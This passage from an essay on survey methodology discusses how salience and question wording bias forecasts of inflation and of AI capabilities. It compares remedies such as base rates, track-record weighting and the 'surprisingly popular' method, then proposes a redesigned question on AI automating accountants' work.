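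Surveys that ask about "inflation" usually get lower and less spread-out forecasts than surveys that ask about "prices in general". In the American test by Hajdini and colleagues, the difference was about three-quarters of a percentage point. According to *Measuring expectations of inflation* (Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw et al., 2017), some people take "prices in general" to mean overall inflation, while others think of the prices they have paid themselves. The second group mostly remember large price changes, so they give higher answers.

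Even with the better wording, many people still think about particular prices. Pavlova (2024), in *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys*, tested both wordings on a representative sample of Germans and also asked what they had been thinking about. Forecasts of "the inflation rate" were closer to 2%, but only about a quarter of the people asked about it had been thinking of inflation as a whole. Many had thought about food and petrol, whichever wording they got. Some may have recognised the word "inflation" and repeated a number they had heard with it, which can make an answer more accurate without making the respondent any better at forecasting.

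The answer format also affects forecasts. When a survey asks people to divide 100% among ranges of inflation, as the New York Fed's does, they tend to assign more probability to an interval if the survey splits it into more ranges. Pavlova asked some people only for the lowest, highest and most likely rate, so they saw no numbers before answering. Their average forecast was more than 1 percentage point higher than that of people who saw the ranges. Seeing the ranges may keep people from extrapolating from the price of butter, or it may lead them to report a lower forecast than they really hold.

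The Michigan survey's practice of asking people to confirm a high forecast raises the same doubt. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues think the cut-off is 5% because US inflation had stayed below that for decades. A respondent may take the question as a hint that she is wrong. Someone who forecast 8% in June 2021 would have been asked to confirm a very good forecast, since inflation over the next twelve months was 9.1%. The interviewer would not have questioned a forecast of 1%.

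### Starting from similar past cases

A forecaster can also set the vivid case aside and start from the base rate, how often something happened in similar past cases. Someone who knew only that 67% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring bot tournament would resolve as "no" could answer 33% to all of them and expect a Brier score of 0.33 × 0.67, or 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. She could then adjust each forecast up or down from 33% based on what she learns about the question.

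Using base rates corrects for the tendency to judge an event by one memorable example. Base rates have predicted well on questions that resemble earlier ones. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat simple rules based on past data.

A forecaster who uses base rates still has to decide which past cases are similar. Suppose AI can do 30% of an accountant's work today and she is forecasting when it will do 50%. She may expect this within a year if she compares it with progress on AI benchmarks, since the best score on the OSWorld computer-use test nearly tripled in 2025. Comparing it with the spread of earlier office software may lead her to expect a decade or more. Both are base rates, and salience can affect which one she thinks of first. Base rates also lag behind when conditions change, which probably made the superforecasters' 2022 AI forecasts less accurate.

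### Giving more weight to people with good records

Pollsters could also give more weight to forecasters who have been accurate before. A common rule makes each forecaster's weight inversely proportional to her past squared error. Before the pandemic, the typical miss was 0.70 points for the Blue Chip economists and 1.22 for the Michigan households. Their weights would be 1/0.70² = 2.04 and 1/1.22² = 0.67, so the economists would get 75% of the total weight.

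From April 2020 to December 2023 the households had smaller errors than the economists, so the rule would have given three-quarters of the weight to the less accurate group. Gourio and Sarma's calculation shows that subtracting each group's past average error from its forecasts would not have made the economists more accurate than the households.

Track records are very useful when many similar questions resolve quickly, which is how Metaculus could pick ten bots that did far better than the bots as a whole. No such record exists for AGI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Weighting people by their accuracy on short-term questions would have made little difference to the 2022 tournament's estimates of long-term risk, because that accuracy had almost no correlation with their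 views on that risk.

### Asking people what others will say

None of these remedies helps when most people share a mistake and a minority knows better. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for such cases. They asked people for their own answer and for the share of others they expected to agree, then chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that was more popular than people had predicted.

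In the 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, only 20% of students knew that strokes killed more Americans than accidents did. A majority vote gets this wrong, and so does a larger majority vote. The predictions in this table are invented, but the votes are the real ones:

| | Students who chose accidents | Students who chose strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all students | 80% | 20% |
| Their average prediction of how many would choose strokes | 10% | 25% |

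On average, the students predict that 13% will choose strokes (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25%). Since 20% do, "strokes" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. The method works here because students who know the answer is strokes also know that accidents get more attention, and so expect to be outvoted, while students who are wrong have no reason to expect much disagreement.

The method could fail if the 20% who chose strokes had only been guessing. Suppose they predicted that 40% would choose strokes and the other students predicted 25%. The average prediction would be 28%, which is more than the 20% who chose strokes, so the method would pick "accidents".

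Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, such as whether a given city is the capital of its state, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. The method depends mainly on some people already knowing the answer, and no one yet knows the answers to questions about the future of AI.

They also depend on people judging each other's views correctly, and there is some evidence that people don't. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, asking when AI systems would be able to feel and perceive, and what date each group would give. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the actual medians, although in one version of the question they estimated their own group's dates accurately.

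Suppose respondents predict that 60% of their colleagues will say "by 2032", but only 45% do. "Later than 2032" is then surprisingly popular, because 55% choose it and only 40% were expected to. A well-informed minority may have spotted a common mistake. Or the people who expect AI soonest may post the most, leading everyone to overestimate their numbers. In that case, the method would favour later dates regardless of how AI actually progresses. At best, asking about other people's answers shows how distorted people's picture of expert opinion is, which is useful to know but is not a forecast of AI.

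### Asking about the present and the change separately

A forecast of next year's level combines a belief about today with a belief about what will change. A respondent might expect 7% inflation next year because she thinks it is 6% now and will rise by a point. If inflation is actually 3% now, her mistake is about the present. Asking about both the present and the future, as Anthropic did with Claude users, would reveal this.

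It is safer to show people the official figure of 3% before asking for a forecast than to add their expected change to that figure afterwards. Adjusting her forecast this way gives 3% + 1% = 4%. But a neighbour who also thinks inflation is 6% may expect it to fall back to 4%, and the same adjustment gives him 3% − 2% = 1%. He surely doesn't believe that, because he expected inflation to return to normal, and it was already normal.

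The remedy works only if the figure is current. LEAP's panellists forecast the spread of generative AI from a baseline that researchers later doubled. Separating the questions also does not correct errors about the pace of change, which have been large for AI. The Claude users' forecasts should provide an early test in mid-2027, if Anthropic measures how much of their work AI can do at that point.

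### Rewriting a question about accountants

A typical survey question might be:

*In what year will AI be able to do most of an accountant's tasks?*

An accountant who is asked when AI will be able to do most tasks may think of the tax return that a chatbot got wrong last week, or of the accounts it reconciled in two minutes. She also has to decide what "able", "most" and "tasks" mean.

The survey designer should first choose what to ask about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates what AI can do from whether firms use it and how society changes as a result. Forecasts of the three can be decades apart. Forecasts of what AI can do can also differ by decades depending on how the question describes it, as the researcher survey's gap between "all tasks" and "all occupations" shows. The question here will cover only what AI can do.

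The question also needs a measure of "most tasks." Suppose AI can do 24 of the 40 tasks in an accountant's job, or 60%. If those are the short, frequent ones, they may take up only 35% of the accountant's hours. Counting tasks would give the frequent ones too much weight, like judging inflation by the prices of frequent purchases such as milk, so the question should weight tasks by hours. Experienced accountants could grade a mixture of human and AI work without knowing which is which, and the result would be the share of hours taken up by tasks that AI passes.

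Respondents should then see the latest result, its date and the earlier results. Suppose the test gave 24% in late 2024, 29% in late 2025 and 35% in late 2026. The share would reach 50% in mid-2029 if it kept rising by 6 points a year, or in late 2028 if it kept growing by about a fifth each year. These dates give respondents a starting point that doesn't depend on last week's tax return. The accountant can also say whether 35% looks right for her own work, so that her experience is recorded but kept out of the forecast.

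Finally, the designer has to choose between asking for a year and asking for a probability. Dreksler and colleagues tried both. When they named the year 2100 and asked for a probability, the public's median answer was 60%. When they named a probability of 90% and asked for a year, the median answer was 2075. People who named a year could not answer "never", which may have pulled those dates earlier. The difference between the two formats was not statistically significant once the researchers had fitted a curve to each person's answers, but these curves fill in a good deal that people didn't say. Asking for probabilities at several dates, with room for "never", is simpler:

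- In November 2026, AI passed a blind test on work that takes up 35% of accountants' hours. The result was 29% a year earlier and 24% the year before that. Does 35% seem too high, too low or about right for the work you know?
- What result do you expect from the same test in November 2027?
- What is the chance that the result will have reached 50% by the end of 2027? By the end of 2029? 2035? 2050? What is the chance that it never will?
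- What examples were you thinking of when you answered?

The designer could also ask respondents to predict what other respondents will say, but should report those predictions separately. The risk formats tested on college graduates, which use "1 in N" with a list of examples, have no obvious use here because the probabilities in these forecasts are not tiny.

Several remedies can't be used here because they need past outcomes that nobody has. AI has not yet gone from 35% to 100% on such a test for any profession, so there is no base rate for the later progress, and benchmark scores are a doubtful substitute. No forecaster has a track record of predicting when professions will be automated. Nobody knows the answer, so there is no informed minority who expect to be outvoted. Supplying facts, changing the wording and asking separate questions can still help, but mostly with the answers for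 2027 and 2029. The answer for 2050 depends on whether progress stops at some kind of work that AI finds hard, and three past results can't show whether it will. A better information sheet will not settle the disagreement, because people with similar training who work at the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree strongly about when AGI will arrive, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

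The near-term questions are still worth asking because they create the missing records. By the end of 2029, researchers could weight respondents by how well they did on the first three tests, and would also know whether accountants who complained about botched tax returns had been too pessimistic.

Rewriting the question has a drawback, because the new question is about a test, while most people who ask about accountants want to know about jobs. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside AI companies suggests that a precise forecast of the test could be a poor forecast of what happens in accounting firms.

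### Losing the early signal

Every method of reducing the effect of salience is based on the assumption that vivid experiences are misleading, but sometimes they are the first sign of a change that hasn't yet appeared in the statistics. This may have happened when American households raised their inflation forecasts in spring 2020.

Consider what the most successful treatment by Coibion and colleagues, a reminder of official figures that lowers forecasts by about 1 point, would have done in two different years:

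| Forecast made | Group | Original forecast | With the reminder | Inflation over the next year | Miss before | Miss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | The survey group with the highest forecast | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.1% | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| April 2025 | Michigan households | 6.5% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.7 | 1.7 |

This assumes that people would have reacted as they did in 2018. The same reminder makes the forecast worse in 2021 and better in 2025, and nobody could have been sure in advance whether it would help or hurt.

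Correcting for salience may be more likely to make forecasts worse for AI, where most scored forecasts have been too low. Showing people the long-run trend and the base rate would probably have lowered some of the more accurate forecasts. An engineer whose coding agent has just finished a week's work overnight may be overreacting to one success, or she may have seen progress that published tests won't show for months.

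Survey designers can collect forecasts both with and without the figures by asking twice. Respondents give a forecast, then see the figures and give another, as in the 2018 experiment. The second forecast is the better one to use in ordinary times. The first preserves what respondents had noticed themselves, and the question about examples helps to interpret it. If first forecasts suddenly rise and most respondents mention the same headline, the headline probably caused the rise. If accountants at forty unconnected firms each describe a different task that AI can do now but could not do in the spring, the designer should doubt the official figure before doubting the accountants.
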